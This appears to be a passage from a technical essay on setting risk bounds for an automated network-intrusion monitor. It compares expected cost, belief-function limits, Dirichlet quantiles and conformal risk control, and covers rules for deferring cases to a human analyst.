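Some harms are hard to put on a common scale. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in the European Commission's text, covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Elkan observes that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness instead of money. That helps when all the outcomes are of one kind, but a single table that contains both an injury and a breach of rights still requires a way to convert one into the other.

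Keeping a separate table and limit for each kind of harm avoids the exchange rate. The monitor would then act alone only if every expected harm were below its limit. This works for vetoing an action, but when each available action exceeds a different limit, someone still has to make the trade-off.

### Rare disasters

Expected cost is probability multiplied by severity, so a rare disaster can have the same expected cost as a frequent small loss. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 20,000 units has an expected cost of 2, the same as letting in a known probe. Many people would not consider these risks equal, particularly if the large loss would put the company out of business.

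Defenders of expected cost reply that the fault lies in the severities. If a loss of 20,000 would close the company, it is more than a thousand times as bad as a loss of 20, and the table should contain a larger number. I find no flaw in the logic, but this reply makes the table harder to fill in and doesn't address the probabilities.

Those probabilities are a particular problem for an evidential classifier. Suppose an intrusion into the payroll database has a severity of 20,000 and the other costs stay the same. Even if all the evidence favours benign, the formula still gives intrusion a count of one, so its probability is $1/S$. Allowing the connection has a lower expected cost than blocking it only if $S$ exceeds about 4,000. For losses based on the logarithm, the target for $S$ is $K + 1/\lambda$, so a monitor with a penalty weight above 0.00025 would block every connection to the database.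 When the severity is extreme, the decision depends on the added count and the penalty weight, and hardly at all on the traffic.

Many organisations avoid such calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid with a few levels of likelihood on one axis and of severity on the other. A petroleum-industry standard, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* entry, describes it as a "user defined" tool for ranking and displaying the components of risk. The matrix's levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. The *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the UK's product-safety regulator, describes four levels of injury severity, from harm that first aid can treat to lasting damage or death. These severity levels are only guidance, and an assessor can change the category if necessary.

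A matrix separates rare disasters from frequent nuisances, and people can often agree that one outcome is worse than another even when they can't agree on how much worse. But it loses information within each cell. Suppose a company calls a likelihood "high" from 10% upwards and a severity "major" from 10 units upwards. A 9% chance of losing 100 units is then "low, major", and an 11% chance of losing 10 units is "high, major". The matrix ranks the second danger above the first, although the second has an expected cost of 1.1 units and the first has one of 9. Moving a boundary slightly can reverse the order. One also can't add up cells to find the total risk from a day's traffic. People sometimes multiply the level numbers, but this wrongly treats ranks as measured quantities.

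These defects matter more for a monitor than for a committee that discusses a dozen hazards a year, because the monitor acts before anyone reviews the individual cases. Ordinal levels may still be useful at an earlier stage. The company could sort its machines into a few severity levels, from the lobby printer at the lowest to the payroll database at the highest, and then write a numerical cost table for each level.

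## The 2023 proposal of a risk bound and its cyber setting

Allowing alert A and allowing alert B have the same expected cost, 2.2, although the monitor has far less evidence about B. In *Human-machine cooperative AI decision-making with heterogeneous data*, Blasch, Bastian and colleagues (2023) proposed a bound on the risk of a decision that relies on evidential deep learning. They presented it at a conference on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Blasch works at the US Air Force's office for scientific research and Bastian at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point.

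The abstract of the 2023 proposal describes risk as including the probability of a decision and the severity of the choice, and says a decision also needs an uncertainty bound. It uses the word "postulate" for its risk bound, and its example is a "notional" analysis of a computer network. The proposal aims to help certify AI systems according to the risk of their decisions, using an analysis that covers both the neural network and its user. The abstract contains no formula for the bound and no measurements, and it reads more like a starting point for discussion than a theorem or an experiment.

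ISO/IEC define risk using the probability of harm, but "the probability of a decision" could mean several things. For alert A, it could be the 80% probability of the class that the monitor picks, the 20% chance that this class is wrong, or the 10% chance of an intrusion, which accounts for 2.0 of the 2.2 units of expected cost. The bound could also apply to the probability alone or to the probability multiplied by the severity. A certifier would have to settle these definitions before comparing two systems.

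### The scorecard behind the proposal

Blasch, Bastian and colleagues want to use the measured risk for one criterion of a scorecard called MAST. According to *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), a paper on designing systems with MAST, a group in a 2019 exchange programme between the US government and private companies devised the scorecard. The group took the nine criteria from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for the reports of US intelligence analysts. The reasoning is that machines that help with analysis should meet standards similar to those for human analysts.

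In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) rate systems from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each criterion. They score several existing tools, including ACT, which links chat messages to objects tracked on video, and WATCHMAN, which searches and combines material from more than 30 sources.

| Criterion | What the rater looks for | ACT | WATCHMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
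| Sourcing | Information about sources and methods | 3 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | An explanation of how uncertain the results are | 2 | 2 |
| Distinguishing | A clear line between results and underlying data | 1 | 3 |
| Analysis of alternatives | Other plausible results, with an assessment of each | 0 | 3 |
| Customer relevance | Information that meets the user's needs | 2 | 3 |
| Logic | Reasoning that the user can follow | 2 | 3 |
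| Consistency | An explanation of changes from earlier results | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy | Accurate judgements with clearly stated likelihoods | 3 | 2 |
| Visualization | Clear and relevant visual information | 2 | 3 |

These scores are illustrations. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen assigned them from earlier published tests with users and did not run a new evaluation.

The 2023 abstract expands MAST as "multi-attribute scorecard table", while the other papers call it the Multisource AI Scorecard Table. Blasch co-wrote papers using both expansions, and the criterion has the same name in each, so both almost certainly refer to the same scorecard.

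For a human analyst, "analysis of alternatives" means presenting other explanations when the matter is uncertain or complex, or when there is a small chance of a serious outcome. The analyst should also explain the evidence for each alternative and its likelihood or implications. A monitor that only labels alert A "benign" would score badly. It would do better if it also gave the chance of an intrusion and the expected loss from each action. A suitable risk bound could also show how much higher the loss might be when evidence is scarce, as it is for alert B.

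A number might also make the criterion harder to waive. ACT scored 0 on alternatives, yet Blasch, Sung and Nguyen consider it good enough because real-time reporting leaves little time to present options. Another tool, MIDAT, also scored poorly, and they say this might prevent its deployment, depending on the context and the user. They leave the acceptable level to the user. A network monitor also works in real time, so its designers could claim the same exemption as ACT. Their case would be weaker if the monitor could calculate a bound automatically and compare it with a limit the company had set beforehand.

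### Do higher scores bring better decisions?

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested whether people trust a system more when it rates higher on MAST. Blasch and Sung co-wrote the paper, so the test is not fully independent. The team built two systems, each with one version designed to score high and one designed to score low. Facewise compares the photo on a traveller's ID with one taken at the airport, and READIT groups and summarises documents for an intelligence analyst.

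The researchers recruited 152 airport security officers for Facewise and kept the results of 146. They recruited 25 intelligence analysts for READIT, of whom 23 finished. Each participant used one version, chosen at random.

| Average result | Facewise, high | Facewise, low | READIT, high | READIT, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust, on a general questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
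| Correct face matches | 77% | 75% | – | – |
| Score of written report (1 to 5) | – | – | 2.82 | 3.33 |

The MAST totals differed significantly for both systems, but the trust scores in the table differed significantly only for Facewise. A second trust questionnaire found no significant overall difference for either system. Performance did not differ significantly in either experiment. Officers with the high-scoring version of Facewise took 13.3 seconds per response, compared with 11.3 seconds for officers with the other version.

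Participants who gave higher MAST ratings also reported higher trust, and the ratings accounted for 31% of the variation in the general trust score for Facewise. But each rating question came with a description of the version's features, so participants were partly confirming what they had just read.

Whether the systems deserved the extra trust is more important. Both versions of Facewise used the same algorithm, which was 95% accurate on its test data but only about 56% accurate on a set of difficult faces. At least half of the 80 pairs in the experiment were difficult. Salehi and colleagues did not examine whether officers trusted the algorithm more when it was right, and they say the connection between MAST and trustworthiness remains an open question.

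The high-scoring version of Facewise also offered little "analysis of alternatives". It displayed one probability that the photos matched and another that they did not, both calculated from the same confidence level. Officers rated it 2.79 out of 4 on this criterion, against 2.33 for the version without these probabilities. Neither version showed how serious it would be to let the wrong person through. A system can therefore improve its rating on the criterion that the risk bound is supposed to serve without measuring severity.

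### Unfamiliar attacks in recorded traffic

For the cyber example to work, a classifier has to recognise traffic that it can't judge reliably. Bastian and three co-authors tested this with Bayesian neural networks, which use many plausible sets of weights instead of one. *Uncertainty-Quantified, Robust Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Wong, Berenbeim and colleagues, 2023) reports training these networks on the contents of individual packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. The study defines the certainty of a prediction as the gap between its two highest class probabilities. Each set of weights gives its own prediction for a packet, so each packet has a distribution of certainty scores.

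Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a machine to make it unavailable, were removed from the training data to test whether the networks would flag them as unfamiliar. On CICIDS-2017, a public collection of five days of network traffic that includes various attacks, one Bayesian network flagged 89.1% of the removed packets at the 5% significance level and 86.9% at the 0.1% level.

The test flags a packet if its certainty scores differ significantly from those of the network's correct predictions overall, or if they are compatible with correct predictions of more than one class. A stricter significance level makes the first case rarer and the second more common, so the levels are not false-alarm rates. One removed packet passed the overall comparison easily and had p-values of 0.891, 0.047, 0.035 and 0.024 for four separate classes. At the 0.1% level, it is compatible with all four, so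 the test flags it. At the 5% level, it is compatible with only one, so by the stated rule it would count as familiar.

Wong and colleagues do not report how many familiar packets the test flags. Without that number, the 89.1% is hard to interpret, because a test that flagged everything would score 100%.

A later study also co-authored by Bastian, *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (Tran, Sander and colleagues, 2025), holds the false-alarm rate fixed. It uses a neural network to compress each packet to 12 numbers and a set of decision trees to classify it. The study compares two kinds of uncertainty score, neither of them evidential. The simpler kind uses only the class probabilities, such as the gap between the two highest. The other comes from a second model that learns to predict when the classifier is wrong.

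The following detection rates are for a false-alarm rate of 5% on the other cases. The unknown attacks were denial-of-service attacks in the 2017 data and one slow-moving type of denial-of-service attack in the 2023 data.

| What the score should detect | Score | CIC-IDS-2017 | ACI-IoT-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's mistakes | Probability gap | 40.1% | 52.9% |
| The classifier's mistakes | Best second model | 53.6% | 58.8% |
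| Unknown attacks | Probability gap | 21.2% | 43.5% |
| Unknown attacks | Best second model | 14.5% | 59.0% |

The second model is better than the simple gap at finding mistakes, but it detects fewer unknown attacks on the 2017 data. Tran and colleagues conclude that second models consistently do better, which is true of how these models rank cases overall but not at this threshold.

Suppose the monitor achieved the 21.2% rate on connections, and one connection in 10,000 was a new kind of intrusion. In a million connections, it would send the analyst about 50,000 familiar ones and 21 of the 100 new intrusions. At the 59.0% rate, it would catch 59, and the analyst would still review about 850 connections for each new intrusion found. Real performance might be somewhat better, because the classifier had misclassified about one in six of the known packets in this test, and such packets tend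 to look uncertain.

The two studies also show why Blasch, Bastian and colleagues ask for standard metrics. Both report a "false omission rate", but Wong and colleagues define it as the share of traffic labelled benign that is malicious, while Tran and colleagues define it as the share of attacks labelled benign. If a monitor classifies 980 benign connections and 20 attacks, and its only errors are five missed attacks, the rate is 0.5% by the first definition and 25% by the second. Only the first gives the chance of harm from allowing a connection the monitor labels benign.

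### An evidential network in a simulated attack

*Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification* (Gaudenzi, Nodari and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Sensoy and Kaplan, uses evidential deep learning to estimate how far an attack has progressed. In a simulated office network, an attacker has to find a credential, such as a password, and use it to enter a target machine. The classifier receives a string of bits describing the state of the network, plus two bits that record whether the attacker has the credential and has reached the target.

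The researchers trained the neural network on ordinary inputs and on copies in which they flipped each bit with a probability of 40%, so that it would learn to assign little evidence to the altered copies. On unaltered test inputs, wrong answers had clearly higher uncertainty than right ones. When the researchers flipped bits in the description of the computer network, uncertainty rose, as it should.

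Flipping the two progress bits instead made the network's uncertainty more similar for right and wrong answers, because a corrupted pair of bits can look exactly like a normal one. An attacker who hid the theft of a credential might cause the same kind of error. The network would then produce strong evidence for the wrong stage, and a bound based on that evidence would be too low.

The favourable results are also limited because the test used the same kind of random corruption as the training, and a new tactic would probably not look like random bit flips. All the activity came from the attacker, so the experiment did not test whether the monitor can separate attacks from harmless traffic, which is its main task. Gaudenzi and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and plan to repeat it with several random seeds.

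### The parts still without a test

None of these intrusion experiments assigns a cost to errors. Wong and colleagues treat a missed attack as worse than a false alarm, but don't say how much worse. Sensoy and colleagues combined evidence with a cost table, but in experiments on digits and photographs. The network experiments therefore provide no support for the severity half of the 2023 proposal or for the bound itself.

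To test a bound, the company would need more than a detection rate. It would have to collect many allowed connections with bounds near 3 on their expected cost, then calculate their average cost. One connection wouldn't be enough, because allowing it costs 0, 2 or 20 under the monitor's table. If more than 15% of the connections turned out to be intrusions, the average would exceed 3 and the bound would have failed for that group. Running the same check on kinds of attack left out of training would show whether the bound rises for unfamiliar attacks.

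The human half of the proposal has only slightly more evidence behind it. Salehi and colleagues measured how well officers performed with an algorithm's help, but the officers judged every case themselves. The experiment did not test an evidential classifier that acts alone on some cases and refers the others.

Certification would also need realistic proportions of benign and attack traffic. Benign packets make up 95% of ACI-IoT-2023, but Tran and colleagues balanced the classes by discarding most of them, so that they made up roughly half of the remaining data. A monitor tested on this mixture would face far more attacks than in the company's network. The test would probably overestimate the losses from allowing connections and underestimate those from wrongly blocking people's work.

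## Three ways to define a risk bound

The 2023 proposal contains no formula for its risk bound, but the wider literature offers at least three ways to construct one. The company could calculate the highest expected cost compatible with the belief masses. It could use the Dirichlet distribution to find a limit that, according to the model, the expected cost probably stays below. Or it could use labelled cases to keep the average loss below a target. These constructions come from different fields, and none is specific to one proposal.

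### The worst cost the belief masses allow

The ordinary expected cost divides the vacuity equally among the classes. A more cautious approach assigns all of it to the class for which the action has the highest cost.

Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews the mathematics behind this approach. A set of class probabilities is compatible with the masses if one can produce it by dividing the mass on each group of classes among the group's members. In standard EDL, the only such group is the full list of classes, so every compatible set has the form

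$$p_k = b_k + r_k v, \qquad r_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k r_k = 1$$

where $r_k$ is the share of the vacuity that goes to class $k$. The expected cost of action $a$ is then $\sum_k b_k c_{a,k} + v \sum_k r_k c_{a,k}$. The first sum is fixed. The second is highest when all the vacuity goes to the class with the greatest severity, and lowest when it goes to the class with the least. This gives an upper and a lower cost:

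$$\overline{C}(a) = \sum_k b_k c_{a,k} + v \max_k c_{a,k}, \qquad \underline{C}(a) = \sum_k b_k c_{a,k} + v \min_k c_{a,k}$$

For allowing alert A, the belief masses contribute $0.09 \times 2 + 0.09 \times 20 = 1.98$, and the vacuity adds between 0 and $0.03 \times 20 = 0.6$. For allowing alert B, the belief masses contribute nothing, and the vacuity adds at most $0.30 \times 20 = 6.0$.

| Action and alert | Lower cost | Expected cost | Upper cost |
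|---|---|---|---|
| Allow A | 1.98 | 2.2 | 2.58 |
| Allow B | 0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Block A | 3.95 | 4.0 | 4.10 |
| Block B | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The alerts have the same expected costs but very different upper costs. For A, the upper cost of allowing is below the lower cost of blocking, so allowing is better whichever compatible probabilities are correct. For B, the ranges overlap and the evidence does not settle the choice. B's two upper costs cannot both occur, because 6.0 requires the missing support to belong to the intrusion class and 5.0 requires it to belong to the benign class.

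A monitor that chose the action with the lowest upper cost would block alert B, although allowing it has the lower expected cost. That may be too cautious. The Hurwicz criterion, which Denœux also reviews, lets the company choose how cautious to be by averaging the upper and lower costs with a weight $h$ on the upper one. For alert B, this average is $6h$ for allowing and $3.5 + 1.5h$ for blocking. The monitor would therefore block only if $h$ were above 0.78.

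Unlike the upper and lower costs, the ordinary expected cost can depend on how the possible scenarios are divided. Denœux illustrates this with an investor who knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur and picks the stock with the best average payoff. If the investor splits one scenario into "with life on Mars" and "without life on Mars", that scenario's payoff counts twice in the average, and a different stock comes out best. Repeating a payoff doesn't change the highest or lowest value, so the split doesn't affect rules that use only those two values.

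Standard EDL loses this advantage because it sets vacuity to the number of classes divided by $S$. Seven units of evidence give a vacuity of 0.30 with three classes and 0.81 with 30. If the company split "intrusion" into 28 named kinds, each with a severity of 20, the upper cost of allowing alert B would rise from 6.0 to 16.2, with no change in the traffic or the possible harm. Fixing the prior weight $W$ at 3 for any number of classes would prevent this. But the company would still have to justify choosing 3, since a weight of 1 would give an upper cost of 2.5.

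The upper cost is a true limit on the expected cost if the real class probabilities are compatible with the masses. For alert A, this requires the real chance of intrusion to lie between 0.09 and 0.12. That range is surprisingly narrow, even if we accept that evidence is a count, because nine intrusions in 97 observations could easily come from a source with a rate of 13% or 14%. Under alert A's Dirichlet distribution, the expected cost of allowing it has about a 24% chance of exceeding the upper cost of 2.58. For alert B, the chance of exceeding 6.0 is only 4.5%.

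The difference arises because vacuity shrinks as $1/S$, while the sampling error of an estimated proportion shrinks as $1/\sqrt{S}$, so the range narrows faster than the statistical uncertainty as evidence accumulates. An upper cost is useful for showing how much a decision depends on missing evidence, but its chance of being too low isn't fixed.

### Compatible probabilities from several networks

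Another way to get a set of plausible probabilities is to use several networks. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) train several Posterior Networks, the density-based relatives of EDL, from different random starting points. The networks' predicted probability distributions and all mixtures of them form a credal set.

Caprio and colleagues use the set to list plausible classes and to decide when to abstain, but adding a cost table is easy. The expected cost of a mixture is the same mixture of the individual expected costs, so the highest value always belongs to one of the networks. Suppose three networks give a connection these probabilities:

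| Network | Benign | Probe | Intrusion | Expected cost of allowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4.2 |

The upper cost is 4.2 and the lower cost is 1.1. This calculation doesn't use vacuity.

The guarantee again depends on the set containing the true distribution, and networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. In the experiments, three-network credal sets detected unfamiliar images better than a single network did, but were still far from reliable. With classifiers trained on CIFAR10, the credal set's epistemic uncertainty was higher for a house-number image than for a familiar image 78% of the time, compared with 75% for a single Posterior Network and 50% for guessing.

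The abstention rule also wouldn't work for the monitor without changes. To save computation, Caprio and colleagues replace the set's total uncertainty with an upper limit that includes the logarithm of the number of networks. They acknowledge that this limit reaches the maximum possible uncertainty whenever there are at least as many networks as classes. With three networks and three classes, the classifier would abstain on every connection. The maximum expected cost doesn't have this problem because it comes directly from the individual predictions.

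Their interval classifier needs only one network. It lets the weight of each class rise by a factor of up to $1 + d$, then rescales the weights to sum to one. To choose $d$, it finds the smallest group of classes whose probabilities total at least 95% and measures how far the total exceeds that target. In their example, four classes have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The top three total 0.98, which gives a $d$ of 1.58 and a probability range of 0.47 to 0.86 for the most likely class.

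For alerts A and B, however, reaching 95% takes all three classes. Their probabilities total exactly 1, so the equation for $d$ has no finite solution. A lower target would give a finite $d$, but the same one for both alerts, because the calculation uses only the mean probabilities. Very confident predictions also make $d$ enormous, which is probably why the average epistemic uncertainty reported for the interval classifier on handwritten digits is about $4 \times 10^{15}$. The interval classifier therefore seems a poor basis for a risk bound that should rise when evidence is scarce.

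### A limit from the Dirichlet distribution

The Dirichlet distribution treats the class probabilities as uncertain, so the expected cost is uncertain too. For a particular set of class probabilities $p$, the expected cost of action $a$ is $\sum_k p_k c_{a,k}$. Averaging over the Dirichlet distribution gives the familiar $C(a) = \sum_k \hat{p}_k c_{a,k}$. How far the expected cost might be from this average depends on the variance of each class probability and on how the probabilities vary together:

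$$\mathrm{Var}(p_k) = \frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(p_j, p_k) = -\frac{\hat{p}_j \hat{p}_k}{S+1}$$

The covariance is negative because one class's probability can rise only if others fall. To get the variance of the expected cost, one multiplies each variance by the squared severity, multiplies each covariance by the two severities involved, and adds everything up. The result simplifies to

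$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_k p_k c_{a,k}\Big) = \frac{\sum_k \hat{p}_k c_{a,k}^2 - C(a)^2}{S+1}$$

The numerator is the variance of the cost of a single connection whose class follows the mean probabilities. The denominator acts like the sample size in the formula for the error of an average.

The numerator for allowing either alert is $0.1 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 400 - 2.2^2 = 35.56$. The standard deviation of the expected cost is therefore $\sqrt{35.56/101} = 0.59$ for alert A and $\sqrt{35.56/11} = 1.80$ for alert B, which is three times as large.

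One way to set a risk bound is to use a quantile of the expected cost's distribution, such as the value it has a 95% chance of staying below. For allowing, this value is 3.3 for alert A and 5.8 for alert B. The company can find it by drawing many sets of class probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution, calculating the expected cost for each, and taking the value that 95% of the results fall below.

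Cantelli's inequality gives a simpler but looser limit. For any distribution with a given mean and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of exceeding the mean by at least $t$ is no more than $\sigma^2 / (\sigma^2 + t^2)$. Setting this chance to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the limit

$$C(a) + \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier is 4.36, so the limit for allowing is 4.8 for alert A and 10.0 for alert B. For blocking alert B, the formula gives 6.6, even though the severity of blocking can never exceed 5. The company should cap each limit at the worst severity.

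All these figures limit the expected cost, which is an average over many connections with the same class probabilities, but not the cost of any single connection. If one in ten connections like alert A is an intrusion, each intrusion the monitor allows will still cost 20, however precisely the model estimates that proportion.

The 95% also describes the model's belief, since it means the Dirichlet distribution gives a 5% probability to higher expected costs. That 5% would match the real frequency of such errors if the flat starting distribution were appropriate and the evidence were a true count of similar connections. Neither is assured, because the training settings largely determine how much evidence a familiar input gets.

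With the logarithm-based losses, for example, raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 changes the target parameters for the same traffic from 81, 11 and 11 to 9, 2 and 2. The standard deviation of the expected cost of allowing it rises from 0.60 to 1.90. As the weight approaches zero, the limit falls to the expected cost, even with few training examples.

Cantelli's inequality doesn't solve this, because the mean and standard deviation it uses still come from the network. It protects only against a wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution.

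### A limit checked against labelled cases

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) starts with a trained model and a setting that makes its output more or less cautious. It uses a calibration set to choose the setting, which guarantees a bound on the average loss even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

For the monitor, the setting can be a threshold on the upper cost of its preferred action. If a connection's upper cost is below the threshold, the monitor acts alone, and the loss is the severity of that action for the true class. If it is above, the analyst takes over, and for now the loss counts as zero. Lowering the threshold sends more connections to the analyst.

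Let $n$ be the number of calibration cases, $\hat{R}$ their average loss at a given threshold, and $B$ the largest loss that any case could have (not to be confused with alert B). The company chooses the least cautious threshold at which this condition holds, and continues to hold at every stricter one:

$$\frac{n \hat{R} + B}{n+1} \le \text{target}$$

Suppose the company has 99 labelled connections and wants an average loss of at most 0.5 per connection. The worst severity is 20. It tries four thresholds:

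| The monitor acts alone if its upper cost is | Total loss on the 99 cases | Plain average | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 180 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| At most 6 | 70 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| At most 4 | 46 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| At most 3 | 26 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The company should choose a threshold of 3. A threshold of 4 has a plain average below 0.5, but it fails the condition because 99 cases are too few to rule out a higher average in future traffic.

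The extra $B$ is the worst possible loss for the next connection, whose actual loss is not yet known. If the average of the known losses and $B$ is within the target, the average of the known losses and the actual new loss is too. The proof uses a second threshold, the least cautious one that keeps the average of all $n+1$ actual losses within the target. The company's threshold is at least as strict, so the new connection's loss under it is no higher. If the new connection is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, its expected loss under the second threshold is their average, which is within the target.

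The extra term determines how many labelled cases the company needs. Even if the monitor causes no loss on the calibration set, $B/(n+1)$ must not exceed the target. With $B = 20$ and a target of 0.5, this takes at least 39 cases. If the worst intrusion causes a loss of 2,000, it takes at least 3,999, or 7,999 if the monitor allows one such intrusion in the calibration set. A method that doesn't use the model's own probabilities must check many cases to rule out rare disasters.

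With enough data, the correction is small. For 999 cases and $B = 20$, the total loss can be up to 480, equivalent to 24 allowed intrusions. Without the correction, an average loss of 0.5 would permit a total of 499.5. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the method isn't needlessly strict. If the cases are independent and their losses don't tend to jump at the same threshold, the expected loss is at least the target minus $2B/(n+1)$, which is 0.46 here.

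The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case would be just as probable in any other order. Randomly chosen connections from one stable period satisfy this, but last year's traffic and next year's attacks probably don't. An attacker who learns what the monitor allows can also send more of it. The loss must never rise as the company sends more cases to review, and must be within the target when the analyst reviews everything.

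### What an average can hide

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states explicitly that the guaranteed average is over both the new case and the random choice of calibration data.

The theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* therefore doesn't guarantee that one company, with one calibration set, will stay within its target. An unlucky sample can make the threshold too lenient.

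Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments show how much this matters. They divided each data set at random into calibration and test cases 1,000 times and measured the average loss on the test cases:

| Task | Calibration cases | Target | Average loss | Standard deviation across splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining polyps on medical images | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Listing the objects in a photograph | 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
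| Placing an image in a hierarchy of classes | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Answering factual questions | 2,500 | 0.3 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

The averages are just below the targets, as the theory predicts. But if the polyp results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the individual splits exceeded 0.1. Most would have exceeded it only slightly, and some of the variation comes from the limited number of test images.

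The guarantee also covers only the average cost, not each case. The average would be 0.5 if one connection in 40 cost 20 and the rest cost nothing. If the costly connections all went to the payroll database, the company couldn't tell from the overall average. It could calibrate a separate threshold for the database, but it would then need at least 3,999 labelled connections to the database alone if the worst one could cost 2,000.

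The average counts reviewed connections as zero, so if the monitor decides only 10% of connections, an average of 0.5 over all connections allows an average of 5 over those it decides. A company that reads the target as a limit on the monitor's own decisions could be wrong by a factor of ten.

The method extends to several kinds of harm. If the company has one limit for financial loss and another for disrupted work, it can calibrate a threshold for each and use the stricter one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that each expected loss then stays within its limit, so the company doesn't have to express one harm in terms of the other.

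### When more review can raise the loss

Suppose each review adds 0.3 to the loss to account for the analyst's time. Sending the analyst a harmless connection that the monitor would have allowed then raises the loss from 0 to 0.3. Because the loss can now rise as review increases, the proof no longer holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the target.

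One fix is to replace each case's loss with the highest loss it would have at the current threshold or any stricter one. The adjusted loss never rises with more review, so the guarantee holds again. But every connection then has an adjusted loss of at least 0.3, because a strict enough threshold would send it to review. With a target of 0.5, this leaves at most 0.2 for actual damage, so the monitor sends far more connections to review than necessary.

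The alternative is to average the losses first and apply the same adjustment to the average. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that this gives a lower curve at every threshold than adjusting each loss separately. However, Angelopoulos and colleagues proved only that this version meets the target as the calibration set grows without limit. For the monitor, the simplest solution is probably to leave review costs out of the loss and limit the analyst's workload separately.

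The same problem arises if the company wants to control the error rate among the connections that the monitor decides. Sending a correct decision to review can raise that rate, since it removes a success from the group. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, derives a looser guarantee for this case. It depends on stability, measured by how many places the threshold moves in the ranking of cases when one case is left out. If $K$ is the largest such move, the guaranteed error rate is the target $q$ plus

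$$\frac{2 \max(q, 1-q)\, \mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

With a target of 5%, 999 calibration cases and an average $K$ of 10, the extra term is 1.9 percentage points. But the published inequality seems to omit a step. The derivation limits excess errors as a share of all cases, so the extra term should be divided by coverage to apply only to the decided cases. If the monitor decides half the connections, the guaranteed error rate would be 8.8% instead of 6.9%.

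### An attack that looks harmless

Suppose an intruder uses a new technique that produces measurements just like those of ordinary traffic, and the network outputs evidence of 97 for benign and none for the other classes. The true cost of allowing the connection is 20. The belief mass for benign is 0.97 and the vacuity is 0.03, so the upper cost of allowing is $0.03 \times 20 = 0.6$. The Dirichlet distribution gives an expected cost of 0.22, a 95% quantile of 0.62 and a Cantelli limit of 1.1. All of these are lower than the corresponding values for alert A, which is probably benign.

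These limits are too low because the evidence is wrong, and more evidence of the same kind would lower them further. With 997 units of evidence for benign, the upper cost would be 0.06. This example is plausible because Tang and colleagues warn that standard EDL can assign very large amounts of evidence even to random noise.

Belief-function theory has a correction for unreliable sources, called discounting, which Denœux uses to combine medical scans. If the company believes with probability $\beta$ that the network is reliable, it multiplies every mass by $\beta$ and adds $1-\beta$ to the vacuity. With $\beta = 0.9$, the upper cost of allowing the attack rises from 0.6 to 2.5, and the upper cost of allowing alert A rises from 2.6 to 4.3. Discounting every connection equally keeps their upper costs in the same order, so any threshold low enough to stop the attack also stops alert A and every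 harmless connection with the same evidence as the attack.

The calibrated threshold of 3 would let the attack through as well. Such attacks barely change the average loss while they make up one connection in 10,000. But if the attacker repeated the technique until it made up one connection in 20, the average could rise by 1.0 and exceed the target of 0.5.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to adjust for a change in the mix of inputs when each input's class probabilities stay the same. The company can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. This would help if the company opened an office that used more video calls, but not with the attack, because measurements that used to indicate benign traffic now sometimes indicate an intrusion.

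They also describe a version for inputs that an adversary can alter. The company lists the changes an attacker could make, such as slowing a connection or padding it with extra data, and replaces each calibration loss with the worst loss over all those changes. The resulting threshold covers disguised forms of the intrusions in the calibration set but requires more review. It covers a new technique only if that technique matches one of the listed changes to a recorded intrusion.

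## Rules for sending cases to a human reviewer

Whether a person should look at a case depends partly on how much of the analyst's time a review takes and on the errors that remain afterwards, so an upper limit on the loss from an automatic action isn't enough to decide.

### Chow's rule

In the 1950s, designers of machines that read printed characters had to decide when a machine should reject a smudged character instead of reading it. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, gave each outcome a weight in advance and looked for the decisions with the lowest expected loss. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting and the relation between rejections and errors.

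Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state Chow's rule for any table of costs. If $\rho$ is the cost of a review, the machine should hand over a case when

$$\min_a C(a) > \rho$$

In words, review is worthwhile when even the best automatic action has a higher expected cost than the review.

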